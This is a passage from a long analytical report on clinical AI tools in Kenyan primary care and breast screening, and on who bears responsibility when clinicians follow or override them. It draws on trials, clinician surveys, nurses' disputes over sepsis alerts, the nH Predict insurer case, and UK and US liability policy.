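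*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics where Penda had randomly given half the clinicians the tool, AI Consult. Independent physicians rated the records of a sample of visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. However, two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI funded the study and helped to analyse it.

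The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without. The tool prevented one diagnostic error in about every 18 visits, so preventing each error took roughly an hour of extra visit time. That is close to the 56 minutes per error in the invented example, although the tool also prevented errors in treatment and history-taking during the same hour.

Penda's staff set the thresholds by rewriting the model's instructions and giving it examples of red, yellow and green cases. At first the tool raised too many red alerts about missing details in patients' histories. It was reasonable to ask for these details, but supplying them all would have forced clinicians to change how they took notes, so Penda made the threshold more lenient. It kept the red alert for missing vital signs, because a clinician can't examine a patient properly without them. Testing also exposed a fault where acknowledging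 one alert triggered another about notes the clinician hadn't finished. Penda added the green tick after it noticed clinicians waiting to see whether a warning would appear.

Alerts were still common after this tuning. At the start of the study, the tool's first response to at least one part of the record was red in 45% of visits. This had fallen to 35% at the end, which suggests that clinicians learned to avoid some mistakes before the tool flagged them.

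In the first month, clinicians who could see AI Consult's red alerts left almost as many unresolved as colleagues for whom the tool ran with its alerts hidden. Penda then coached the clinicians and told each one how often they left alerts unresolved and how they ranked among their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in the group that saw the alerts and stayed at 40% in the other. Korom and colleagues describe the rankings as positive encouragement, but the rankings also pressured clinicians to comply, and an alert rejected for a good reason counted the same as one the clinician hadn't read.

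### The randomised trial of patient outcomes

A later trial tested whether the tool helped patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers and followed 9,691 of their patients between April and July 2025. They counted a treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis or death.

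Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the AI and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers found that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI (95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher). Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which is misleading because the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with the AI. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures. Bilal Mateen, one of them, estimates that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

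Clinicians with the tool did record better diagnoses and treatment plans, according to a panel of Kenyan family physicians. Consultations lasted a median of 11 minutes in both groups, so the longer visits in the first study may not be inevitable.

The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts. It rated 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed 19.5% of the alerts fully and 57.3% partly, and ignored the rest. The panel thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28.4% of cases. If the panel was right, clinicians with the final say often left good advice unused, as physicians seem to have done in the experiments with chatbots. But the panel judged from records, and the clinicians may have had reasons they didn't write down.

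Clinicians can also accept advice they should reject. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had physicians review 1,469 records from an earlier version of the tool, which gave advice only when clinicians asked for it. The physicians found actively harmful recommendations in 115 records (7.8%), and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final notes. Penda's own audit of 100 cases had found no harmful advice. If the true rate was 7.8%, the chance of finding none in 100 cases was about 3 in 10,000, so the two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards. A hospital that relies on its own small audit to decide which outputs clinicians can skip may badly misjudge the risk.

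### Who sets the threshold, and who answers for it

| Design | What clinicians still decide | Who set the threshold | What clinicians may not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden: one or two readers | Every recall | Researchers, using scores the developer calibrated | Nothing, but most scans lose their second reader |
| Germany: normal tags and late alerts | Every recall | It came with the product, calibrated on past German scans | Nothing |
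| Córdoba: low-risk scans unread | Recalls among the scans they read | Researchers, in advance, on the developer's scale | About two-thirds of scans |
| Kenya: traffic light | Every diagnosis and treatment | The clinics' staff, with feedback from clinicians | Yellow advice they don't open |

In Sweden and Germany, a radiologist looks at every scan and can explain the decision. But under the Swedish design, one radiologist is often responsible for a scan that two would otherwise have read. If that radiologist misses a cancer that a second reader would probably have caught, the screening programme contributed to the miss by removing the second reader.

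In Córdoba, if a woman's cancer scored 7 or below, no radiologist reviewed her scan, so the obvious parties to answer for the missed cancer are the programme that adopted the threshold and the company that built the scoring system. An NHS trust that did the same might be liable because of its non-delegable duty to patients. A claim against the developer would be harder if the tool had performed as advertised, unless the developer had agreed to accept liability. Eisemann and colleagues think guidelines should define when AI can replace human readers, after an assessment that includes the legal implications.

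The World Medical Association's demand that physicians review every output seems to rule out the Córdoba design. The association's exception for well-defined tasks might allow the design, provided a human remains accountable. The most suitable person would be whoever approved the threshold, because that decision left scans unread.

In the Kenyan trial, clinicians "retained full responsibility" for managing patients, and the national medical device regulator decided that the tool fell outside its remit. Clinicians saw every patient but not necessarily every alert. In the first study, an infant with fever and low oxygen died after the tool had raised several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. The alerts weren't reliably visible at that stage, and Korom and colleagues couldn't establish whether the clinician had seen them. In the group without the tool,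 a young adult with chest pain died after the hidden version had raised red alerts that the clinician couldn't see. Both cases would look like ignored warnings in a log that records only what the software produced, so an investigator also needs to know what appeared on the screen to judge the clinician fairly.

### Whether selective review takes control away

Clinicians can't override a decision they never see, and in Córdoba the threshold settled thousands of cases before any radiologist opened a scan. Even when radiologists see every scan, the AI can influence how they read it. Hernström and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the risk scores to create a "beneficial bias" that would make them recall fewer women with low-risk scans and miss fewer cancers in high-risk ones. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that tagging scans as normal may exploit automation bias. Their radiologists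 spent a median of 16 seconds on scans with the tag and 30 seconds on scans with neither a tag nor a safety-net alert.

Defenders of selective review can reply that clinicians who have to check everything have little control either, because they don't have time to check it well. The doctors in the MedStar simulation reviewed every drafted message and still missed most of the errors. Radiologists in the screening studies exercised judgement over the cases that reached them, rejecting most of the extra-high-risk flags in Sweden and about half of the safety-net alerts in Germany.

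The German figures show that radiologists found far more cancers per hour of reading in scans with alerts than in scans tagged normal. At the average of 39 seconds, reading each scan tagged normal once would take about 1,680 hours, or 84 hours for each of the 20 cancers found. Reading the 2,233 scans with alerts, at a median of 99 seconds, would take about 61 hours, or 18 minutes for each of the 204 cancers. The second estimate is probably low, because a median gives little weight to the longest readings, but the gap is still very large. Radiologists also recalled 1,905 women whose scans were tagged normal, nearly all of whom did not have cancer.

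This is a strong argument for selective review in screening, but selective review moves much of the control from the radiologist to whoever sets and monitors the threshold. A threshold can also stop working well when the clinical setting changes. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes running Google's mammography system at 12 NHS sites without letting it affect care. The live scans differed enough from the earlier data that the researchers had to recalibrate the threshold.

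An audit of unread scans would need a very large sample, because radiologists in the German AI group found only one cancer for about every 7,700 scans tagged normal. A smaller sample might be enough to detect a serious breakdown, but a modest decline would show up mainly in interval cancers, months or years later. To keep real control, clinicians would need a say in where the threshold is set, access to these results and the authority to bring back full reading.

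Selective alerts may also concentrate legal risk. The German safety net alerts radiologists only when they disagree with it, so they overrode the AI each of the 1,156 times they rejected an alert. Eisemann and colleagues need further follow-up to learn how many of those decisions were right. If one of the women later sues, the dismissed alert could count against the radiologist, as it did with mock jurors. It might help the radiologist's defense that they first read the scan without AI.

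### From screening to the bedside

*Augmentation or erosion?* separates finding something in an image from open-ended clinical reasoning, and reports the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy. In mammography, the AI and the radiologist work from the same complete image to answer one main question, whereas the Kenyan tool receives only what the clinician has typed. In three of the 12 safety reports from the first study, the tool couldn't have helped because the record lacked the necessary detail or the patient had left too early.

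Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert pointed out his raised heart rate, which prompted her to listen to his chest. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. She finds the tool's recommendations helpful about half the time and seldom wrong.

A lack of alerts is also much less reassuring in a clinic than a normal tag is in screening. Physicians found diagnostic errors in 20.5% of the Kenyan visits where the tool's final response on the diagnosis was green, and treatment errors in 33.6% of those where its final response on treatment was green. Many of these errors were less serious than a missed cancer, and the physicians often disagreed with one another, but a clinic still could not treat a green response as proof that a case needs no further thought.

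Screening programmes can also learn what they missed, because cancer registries record the cancers that appear later, whereas a primary care clinic may never hear from a patient it misdiagnosed. Much of the reduction in workload in the Swedish trial came from removing a second reader, and most patients at the bedside don't have one.

The German safety net is easier to adapt. With a similar design, the endocrinologist would examine the thyroid first and see the AI's opinion only if she was about to dismiss a nodule that the tool rated highly suspicious. She would no longer have to review flags on nodules she already meant to biopsy. But she would still get the alert about the apparent cyst and face the same dilemma.

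## Surveys, interviews and disputes about AI that clinicians are required to use

The trials in screening and primary care recorded what clinicians did with an AI tool, but seldom whether they felt free to do otherwise. Surveys and interviews can cover this, but the answers depend a good deal on who asks, how they word the question and who replies. Many of the organisations that ask have an interest in the result.

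### Surveys by a doctors' association and a nurses' union

In the American Medical Association's 2026 survey, 31% of physicians put clear liability frameworks first when ranking regulations that might increase their trust in AI. A doctor could have put liability first without ever worrying about a lawsuit over AI, because the other options mattered less. The ranking shows what doctors want from regulators, but not how many have taken the blame for a tool's mistake or had to use a tool they distrusted. The association also lobbies on doctors' behalf, including over liability.

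National Nurses United, a large US union of registered nurses, has asked more directly about required use. Lisa Bannon's *When AI Overrules the Nurses Caring for You*, in the Wall Street Journal, reported the union's 2023 survey of 1,042 nurses. About 24% said an algorithm had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in patients' best interest. Of those nurses, 17% said they could override the algorithm, 34% said they needed permission from a doctor or supervisor, and 31% said they weren't allowed to override it. That last group is about 78 nurses, or 7% of everyone who answered. The question covered staffing as well as patient care, so some of them may have been objecting to how many nurses a program assigned to a shift.

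The union surveyed more than 2,300 nurses in early 2024. About half said their employers used software to score how much nursing care each patient needed, and 69% of those nurses said the scores differed from their own assessments. The survey couldn't show whether the nurses or the software was right.

The union campaigns against hospitals' use of these systems, and nurses with a grievance are more likely to answer its questions. Elsevier has roughly the opposite interest, since it sells products to clinicians, but many nurses in its survey also felt that decisions about AI seldom reflected their views. The finding that nurses have little say is more convincing because two organizations with such different interests both reported it. The union's figures on overrides have no such support and are more than two years old.

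### The UK's call for evidence

The UK's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare advises the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices. Before publishing its *Recommendations for a future regulatory framework* (2026), the commission held an open call for evidence from 19 December 2025 to 2 February 2026. It received 761 responses, about two-thirds from individuals and the rest from organisations.

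According to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026), 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework is sufficient, but the question covered only safety and performance standards. The MHRA's summary of responses (2026) shows that disagreement ranged from 58% to 81% between groups and was highest among patients and the public, so a different mix of respondents would have produced a different overall figure. Respondents also chose to take part and could skip any question, so none of the percentages can be taken to represent British clinicians or patients in general.

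Respondents also answered a question about the law on liability for AI tools. Half of the health professionals chose "insufficient", which the form defined as existing laws being unfit for AI. Another 36% said existing laws work for most cases but leave gaps. Organisations that provide healthcare answered similarly (49% and 33%). Among patients and the public, 75% thought the laws unfit. In industry, 62% saw only gaps and 14% thought existing laws sufficient.

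Most health professionals who responded were unhappy with the law, but their answers don't show what they disliked about it. A doctor who thought the law was clear but unfair to clinicians had no option for that view, and would probably have chosen "insufficient", the same answer as a patient who thought the law made it too hard to win compensation.

The last question asked respondents to explain, in up to 500 words, who should be liable when a patient has a bad outcome involving AI. The form offered two scenarios, one in which the professional "incorrectly" overrides a tool that is right and one in which the professional "incorrectly" trusts a tool that is wrong. Both attribute the mistake to the clinician, and neither mentions a hospital that required the tool or a fault that nobody at the bedside could see.

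Even with this prompting, many respondents wanted liability to be shared. Some would place it mainly on the professional, some on the healthcare provider and some on the manufacturer. One health professional wrote that liability should depend on control, reasonable reliance and the adequacy of safeguards, "rather than defaulting to individual clinicians". Health professionals also stressed that clinicians should remain accountable for their clinical judgement. The MHRA describes a strong consensus that accountability should not rest with one person or institution, but it doesn't say how many respondents took each view. Several organisations that replied, including the Medical Protection Society and Microsoft, would gain or lose from a change in the law.

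### Accepting the final say but not all of the blame

Interviews can explain how someone might want clinicians to stay responsible and also want others to share the blame. For *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, researchers interviewed 40 staff at one NHS trust in the West Midlands. Twenty-eight thought clinicians should bear primary responsibility for patient outcomes, and 23 thought developers or the institution should share accountability. At least 11 must have held both views, because the two figures add up to 51.

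One doctor mentioned signing the treatment orders and asked how much of the blame for wrong advice falls on the developers. An administrator described logging every AI recommendation and whether staff followed it, so that the trust could investigate both the algorithm and the users if errors recurred. Investigators could use such a log to clear a clinician whose tool had a known fault, or to single out one who often overrides the tool. But clinicians worried that the AI logs didn't feed into the trust's process for investigating serious incidents. If the logs don't, an investigator may have to judge a clinician's decision without knowing what the tool had displayed.

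The sample was unusual in that 17 of the 28 clinicians were scientists or technicians of the kind who work in laboratories, while six were doctors and two were nurses. Another 18 people declined to take part. Some junior staff gave their views in groups that included senior colleagues, which may have discouraged them from disagreeing.

Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, interviewed 22 doctors, nurses, pharmacists and other professionals between November 2025 and February 2026. A senior cardiologist described the same dilemma as the endocrinologist's in the thyroid case, and said it was "not a level playing field". He said that if he rejects the AI's advice and the patient does badly, people will ask why he didn't follow it, but if he follows advice that turns out to be wrong, he is still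 responsible as the professional.

A psychiatrist in the study said that Jordanian law doesn't settle whether the doctor, the hospital or the software company would be liable. Several participants wanted each party to have defined responsibilities, with legal protection for clinicians who rely in good faith on a validated tool. Until then, many said they would stick to conventional practice whatever the AI recommended, perhaps because they feel legally exposed whether or not they follow it. The mock-juror experiments would instead encourage following the AI, since those jurors were generally kinder to doctors who agreed with it.

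An intensive care nurse in Jordan said that if she thought a doctor's order based on the AI's advice was wrong, she had no accepted way to say so. "Nurses carry risk but not authority," she said. A senior cancer nurse there said she couldn't evaluate an algorithm herself, so her trust in it depended on whether the hospital had verified it. For these nurses, a right to override the AI would have to include a right to challenge the doctor who had accepted its advice.

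Stroud, Curtis and colleagues (2025), in *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, put hypothetical cases to 21 psychiatrists and 21 family doctors in one US health system. One psychiatrist said that if a doctor trusted the machine and the patient died by suicide, it would still be the psychiatrist's fault. A family doctor worried that a tool's suicide-risk flag would create liability if the doctor talked to the patient and concluded that there was no immediate danger, and the patient then died by suicide.

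That case is harder than the thyroid one. An endocrinologist who doubts a flag can order a biopsy, but a psychiatrist has no comparable test for suicidal intent and has to rely largely on the conversation. Another family doctor pointed out that a warning is of little use if no counsellor is available. The doctor would then have a record of the risk but no way to reduce it, and so would have less control over the outcome than someone reading the record might assume.

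The US doctors also disagreed about workload. Some hoped AI would take over paperwork, which one blamed for much of doctors' burnout. Others expected extra data entry and more referrals, including false positives. Stroud and colleagues interviewed the doctors between February and April 2022, before ChatGPT was released, so they were predicting the effects of tools that most had not used. Later measurements partly support both views. AI scribes save a little time on notes, but most sepsis alerts are false alarms.

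Many of the Jordanian participants were also talking about future tools. These studies can show how clinicians reason about responsibility, but not how often anyone actually blames a clinician for following or overriding AI. Clinicians in the three countries reasoned similarly, which suggests that their reasoning doesn't come from one country's law.

### Clinicians who govern AI in their spare time

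Some clinicians try to gain more control by helping to choose and monitor the tools. For *The ‘Wild West’ of Medicine*, Ganesh, Schiff and Anderson (2025) interviewed 22 people in the US and UK between March 2024 and March 2025, mostly radiologists and medical physicists. Fifteen helped govern AI at their own hospital, in a professional society or both.

Some had this work in their job descriptions, but many did it voluntarily. A British clinical scientist said that staff did it without money or other resources "because we think it's the right thing to do". Some hospitals relied on medical students or doctors in training, who soon move on. Most physicians in the American Medical Association's survey wanted a role when their practice adopted AI, but taking one without paid time adds to their workload.

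Volunteers also have limited power. One American committee rarely rejected a tool, because a member feared that colleagues would bypass it if it said no too forcefully. A British radiologist wanted to test products on local patients before the hospital bought them, but procurement rules allowed the hospital only to score the evidence vendors supplied. The X-ray algorithm that had learned to recognise its original hospital could pass that kind of review.

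Almost all participants agreed that the clinician using a tool bears final responsibility for the patient's outcome, usually meaning whoever had signed or acted on the report. They were much less sure who should check that the tool keeps working. Some thought each department should, while others preferred a national body or an independent third party. An American radiologist said their hospital lacked the resources to check and so trusted vendors to report on their own products. Ganesh and colleagues see a risk of moral crumple zones here, because the person with final responsibility may have no way of knowing that the tool has got worse.

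A single disagreement with an AI tool can create work for several people. A British radiologist described a case in which AI reported a brain bleed that the radiologist reviewing the scan did not see. The treating doctor had seen the AI result and insisted, in the middle of the night, that the radiologist call a specialist at another hospital to confirm that there was no bleed. The radiologist had the authority to override the AI, but the treating doctor's trust in it weakened that authority.

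The scribe studies measured the time clinicians spent in patients' records, so they would not have counted that phone call or an evening spent on an AI committee. Nobody appears to have measured the time such work takes, so the testimony about it cannot be compared with the measured workload.

### Nurses and sepsis alerts

The best-documented disputes over required use concern sepsis alerts. In Bannon's Wall Street Journal article, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California described an alert for a patient with leukaemia. She had cared for cancer patients for 15 years and was sure he didn't have sepsis. Leukaemia can change the white blood cell count much as an infection does, and she said the algorithm didn't allow for this. She said the hospital's protocol required her to draw blood for tests. She could skip this if a doctor agreed, but she believed she would face discipline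 if she turned out to be wrong. She drew the blood, which exposed the patient to some risk of infection and added to his bill.

*As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* (Matthew Perrone, Associated Press, 2025) describes a more dangerous case. A computer flagged a new patient in a Nevada emergency department for sepsis, and the protocol called for a large dose of intravenous fluid. The nurse discovered that the patient was on dialysis. Failing kidneys can't clear extra fluid, so a large dose could have done serious harm. The nurse said he raised this with the supervising nurse, who told him to follow the protocol. A doctor then ordered a slower infusion instead.

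Both allegations rest mainly on the nurse's account, and no court, regulator or independent investigator has made a finding on either. Hospitals can reasonably defend such protocols in general because sepsis can kill within hours and a standard response prevents staff from dismissing early signs. This defence is stronger for a blood test than for a treatment that could harm the patient.

In both cases, the hospital's protocol, rather than the software, turned a risk score into an instruction, and the nurse needed someone more senior to cancel it. Regulators would probably consider a clinician to have been "in the loop" both times because a nurse saw the alert before anyone acted on it, but the nurse had less control than that term implies.

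The nurses' complaints fit the measurements of sepsis alerts fairly well. Most patients flagged by Epic's newer model didn't develop sepsis, so a nurse who doubted every flag without looking at the patient would usually have been right, but would also have dismissed every case of sepsis the model caught. Being right about one alert therefore doesn't show that a nurse could safely ignore alerts in general. The Nevada case is stronger evidence because the nurse had found a specific reason why the standard treatment was unsafe for that patient.

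A single case like this can prove that a protocol let a dangerous instruction reach the bedside, but not how often that happens or how many patients did well because a nurse followed an alert she doubted. To find out, a hospital would have to record each objection to an alert and what happened to the patient afterwards, including cases where the nurse was wrong.

### The insurer's length-of-stay target

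The other well-known dispute involves staff at NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the US insurer UnitedHealth Group that managed care for older patients recovering in nursing homes and rehabilitation centres. An algorithm called nH Predict estimated how long each patient would need to stay. In *UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm to cut off Medicare patients’ rehab care* (2023), the STAT journalists Casey Ross and Bob Herman reported that managers had told staff to keep stays within 3% of the predicted days in 2022 and within 1% in 2023. They drew on internal documents and interviews with former employees, who said that staff risked losing their jobs if they missed the target.

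For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to each patient, a case manager couldn't allow even one extra day. If it applied to the average over a caseload, they could give one patient more time only by giving others less. In either case, a case manager couldn't often disagree with the predictions, however good their reasons.

UnitedHealth replied that it didn't use nH Predict to make coverage decisions. It said the tool was a guide to the care a patient might need, and that the company based coverage on the terms of the patient's plan and the criteria of Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. Both accounts could be partly true, because this reply concerns the formal decision to stop paying, while the former employees were describing pressure on the staff whose work came before that decision.

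Families of patients sued the company in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023, alleging that it had used the algorithm in place of doctors' judgement. They said more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed. That is not the tool's error rate, because very few patients appeal and those who do probably have stronger cases. In February 2025, without deciding whether the allegations were true, the judge allowed claims for breach of contract to go ahead and dismissed most of the others because federal Medicare law took precedence.

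A US Senate subcommittee reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance business, denied 22.7% of requests for this type of care in 2022, up from 10.9% in 2020. The increase is consistent with what the former employees said, but other changes in the company's review process could also have caused it. The figures don't show why an individual case manager agreed with a prediction.

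This dispute involves two groups of clinicians. The case managers, some of whom had trained as nurses or therapists, worked under the target. The doctors and therapists who treated the patients didn't use nH Predict, but they had to plan a discharge or support an appeal when the insurer stopped paying. They kept full authority over their clinical advice but lost much of their control over whether the patient could follow it.

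### Why so few malpractice claims are visible

Claims should eventually show whether clinicians' fears about liability are justified. The claims body NHS Resolution published its AI guidance, *Guidance on scheme coverage and liability issues*, to accompany the national commission's report in September 2026. NHS Resolution describes AI in clinical practice as "still relatively novel from a claims perspective" and says case law has not yet clarified the standard of care. It expects patients to sue the NHS body that treated them far more often than the developer, and it asks hospitals to report potential AI claims early.

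Members of the public have used freedom-of-information requests to ask how many negligence cases involve AI. One person asked NHS Resolution how many negligence reports between November 2023 and November 2025 arose from doctors using AI to help with diagnosis. Another, in *Artificial Inteligence (FOI_6764)*, asked about cases from 2022 to 2024 and suggested a keyword search, expecting that AI would not be a recorded category. A keyword search would not find a claim over a missed cancer if nobody knew or mentioned that software had cleared the scan, and it might pick up a claim in which AI had nothing to do with the harm.

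A broader request covered claims from 2014/15 to 2024/25 in which software, AI or another technology was a primary cause. NHS Resolution filed it under *Equipment malfunction, Problems with Medical Records, or Lack of Facilities (FOI_7730)*. None of those headings would distinguish a faulty AI tool from a broken infusion pump or a lost file, and none would fit a claim in which the tool worked and a doctor wrongly overrode it.

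There are enough clinical claims that a fair number involving AI could go unnoticed. NHS Resolution received 15,236 new clinical claims in 2025/26, up from 14,428 the year before, according to its *Annual report and accounts 2025/26*. If AI had played a part in one in every thousand, that would be about 15 claims, spread over many hospitals and specialties.

Reported cases are also few because claims take time to emerge. NHS Resolution warns in its guidance that it may take several years to become clear that an AI tool has caused harm, and a patient then needs time to bring a claim. Most of the tools discussed here came into wide use only recently. Many patients won't know that AI was used in their care, and claims settled out of court produce no judgment.

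Reports of safety incidents could give an earlier warning than lawsuits, but they are also incomplete. In the responses to the MHRA, health professionals said that staff under-report incidents in general, partly because they are too busy. Clinicians with the most checking to do may therefore be the least likely to report what they find. Some health professionals also didn't realise that the Yellow Card scheme, through which anyone can report problems with medicines and devices, already covers AI devices.

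The small number of visible claims is equally weak evidence that AI is safe and that clinicians are being held responsible for its faults. Better records could eventually show which is true. NHS Resolution advises hospitals to record which tool and version were in use at a given time, and why staff followed or overrode a recommendation. With those records, an investigator looking at a delayed thyroid cancer diagnosis could find out whether a tool had flagged the nodule, and whether the same version had been raising false alarms all month.

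## Policies, contracts and insurance that share the responsibility

Much of what clinicians dislike about AI results from decisions by employers, vendors, insurers and lawmakers. Several professional bodies have policies saying those parties should take more of the responsibility, but the policies are not binding, and the contracts and insurance terms that are binding often leave the clinician no better off.

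### The American Medical Association's mandate clause

The American Medical Association has made some of the most specific proposals, which Gold (2026) reprints in *Medical Staff Oversight of Hospital Augmented Intelligence* along with a newer one for hospitals. Under a 2019 policy, nobody should penalise physicians for not using AI while regulation, validation and standards of care are "in flux". The association also opposes making AI use a condition of licensure, participation, payment or coverage, much as the World Medical Association does.

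The policy's protection against penalties ends once matters settle, but it doesn't specify who decides when they have. A hospital could argue that a sepsis model already used in 731 hospitals is settled technology, even though most of the patients it flags don't have sepsis. The policy's list of forbidden conditions also omits employment, so it may not cover a hospital that tells its salaried doctors to use an AI scribe.

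In another clause, the association says that any person or organization that mandates the use of an AI system "must be assigned all applicable liability" if that use "prevents mitigation of risk and harm".

Whether the hospital must pay depends largely on the word "prevents" in the clause. The Nevada nurse said his supervisor told him to follow a protocol that called for a large dose of fluid, although the patient was on dialysis. If he had given it and the patient had come to harm, the hospital's rule would have prevented him from reducing the risk, and the clause would make the hospital pay. The endocrinologist, however, can still override the thyroid tool's flags even if her hospital orders her to use it, so the hospital would argue that its order did not prevent her from reducing the risk.

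Most clinicians in the loop are more like the endocrinologist: they are allowed to reject an output but lack the time or information to do it well. A clause that also applied when a mandate "substantially hinders" mitigation would cover more of them. But because the party issuing the mandate takes "all" the liability, a hospital that set short appointments would have to pay in full for a doctor who ignored an allergy recorded at the top of the page. A proportionate share would be fairer in such cases. The word "applicable" also limits the clause to redirecting liability that the law already recognises, so the clause has no effect if the law holds nobody liable for a faulty output.

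In 2024 the association added a clause stating that physicians should not be liable for a tool's performance if they neither knew nor had reason to know of concerns about its quality and safety. That would protect a doctor who relied on the X-ray algorithm that had learned to recognise its original hospital. However, nearly every tool has raised some concerns. The association also wants extensive disclosure from developers, including where their training data came from and how performance might drift. A doctor who receives all of this has reason to know about many weaknesses that she has no time to consider, so fuller disclosure could shrink her protection. A better test would be whether she could have acted on the information for her patient.

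These policies don't reduce the amount of checking physicians must do. The association wants physicians to give consent and do a final review before AI creates any record on their behalf. It also defines the qualified human in the loop as a licensed physician who could provide the same service without AI. This definition leaves out the nurses who answer sepsis alerts, and it relies on doctors keeping the skills to work without AI.

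Whoever mandates or builds a tool would bear the costs only if lawmakers, courts or hospitals adopted the clauses, because the association's policy mainly guides its own lobbying. Nobody seems to have tested whether a hospital that followed the clauses would treat its clinicians more fairly or harm fewer patients.

### The UK commission's recommendations

The UK's national commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. Under these, manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators would each have their own responsibilities, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. Contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers should set out the risk controls and regulatory commitments that each side has accepted. The commission hopes this will keep frontline staff from being "left carrying the full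 weight of post-deployment responsibilities".

A contract could, for instance, require the thyroid tool's developer to announce each update and the hospital to retest the tool before installing it. If false alarms doubled after an update, an investigator could ask which of them had broken its promise before asking what the endocrinologist should have noticed. The developer and the hospital would both bear some cost. But the endocrinologist isn't a party to the contract, and she usually couldn't enforce a promise in it to train her or give her more time.

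Contracts may matter most for AI scribes. HTN reports that the MHRA doesn't regulate scribes as medical devices if they only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which investigates risks to patients in England, supports shared responsibility and has opened an investigation into scribes in hospitals. In *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026), it describes their safety implications as "not fully understood".

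Sharing responsibility can also bring back the problem of many hands. Health Innovation Network's *Aligning vision and reality* argues that the danger is in defining responsibility poorly, not in sharing it. That seems right, but it demands a lot of whoever drafts the definitions.

The National AI Commission did not settle who pays when a tool fails, although its minutes show that members agreed early that unclear liability was a significant barrier to adoption. Medical Protection, the Medical Protection Society's service for doctors, welcomed the commission's recognition that clinicians could become "liability sinks", who absorb liability for a tool's failures, but was disappointed that it made no specific recommendations on product liability law. The Law Commission is reviewing that law separately. Until Parliament changes it, responsibility will have to be shared mostly through contracts.

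The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). Acceptance doesn't change the law or any contract. Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026) lists some of the first steps. The MHRA promised draft guidance by December 2026 on managing changes to AI devices, and a consultation in 2027 on how to classify them. It is also testing ways to monitor tools after hospitals start using them, through its AI Airlock, a programme in which developers and regulators work out how to regulate new products. These steps concern the safety of devices more than compensation.

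They also depend on hospitals having people to do the monitoring. In *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), Jennifer Dixon, head of the commission's research partner, the Health Foundation, says "the real test" will be whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems for it.

### What NHS indemnity pays for

An indemnity is a promise to pay claims made against someone else. NHS Resolution provides one for negligence claims across the full range of NHS clinical services, whether or not they use AI. It covers trials and pilot projects involving the diagnosis, treatment or care of an NHS trust's patients. It also covers staff who use AI in ways their employer hasn't approved, provided they do so in the course of their employment and for NHS patients. So a hospital doctor doesn't lose cover just for putting a clinical question to an unapproved chatbot.

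The schemes don't pay to defend someone who wilfully departs from the proper processes and faces criminal charges of gross negligence. They cover treatment of a trust's private patients only if the income goes to the trust rather than the clinician.

NHS doctors and nurses seldom risk their own money on a negligence claim, but they may still have to defend their decision to an employer, a professional regulator or a court. NHS Resolution tells them always to check an AI result, like any other test, before making a clinical decision. If a hospital has left them no time to check, this advice could still make an unchecked result look like their lapse.

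The hospital has more money at stake. NHS Resolution advises it to require the manufacturer to hold enough indemnity cover, and to agree with the manufacturer on a clear way to recover money after a claim. A hospital may instead agree to carry the manufacturer's risk, but NHS Resolution warns that this could expose it to additional liability. For example, the hospital could have to repay the manufacturer if a patient sues the manufacturer directly. That debt would come from the contract, so a scheme for negligence claims might not cover it.

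The schemes already pay large numbers of ordinary claims, so the evidence for them is stronger than for most of these arrangements. The advice on contracts is so far based on little experience of recovering money from AI vendors.

### Vendor contracts that disclaim liability

US hospitals have no national scheme to back them, so their contracts with software vendors matter more. Vendors commonly don't guarantee that the product is accurate, cap their liability at a multiple of the fees, and require the hospital to agree that its clinicians make every medical decision. Some also ask the hospital to indemnify them against patients' claims.

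Vendors were using contracts to avoid liability before the current AI tools existed. In 2009, Ross Koppel and David Kreda described in JAMA how makers of electronic health records used "hold harmless" clauses to avoid liability even when their software contributed to an error. The vendors reasoned that a trained clinician should notice the mistake. This reasoning resembles the learned-intermediary doctrine, except that the vendor writes the rule into the contract instead of leaving it to a court.

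A contract between a vendor and a hospital doesn't bind the patient, who can still sue anyone the law allows. It mainly determines who ultimately pays. A low cap on the vendor's liability can therefore undo much of what product liability reform achieves if the hospital has agreed to repay whatever the vendor loses.

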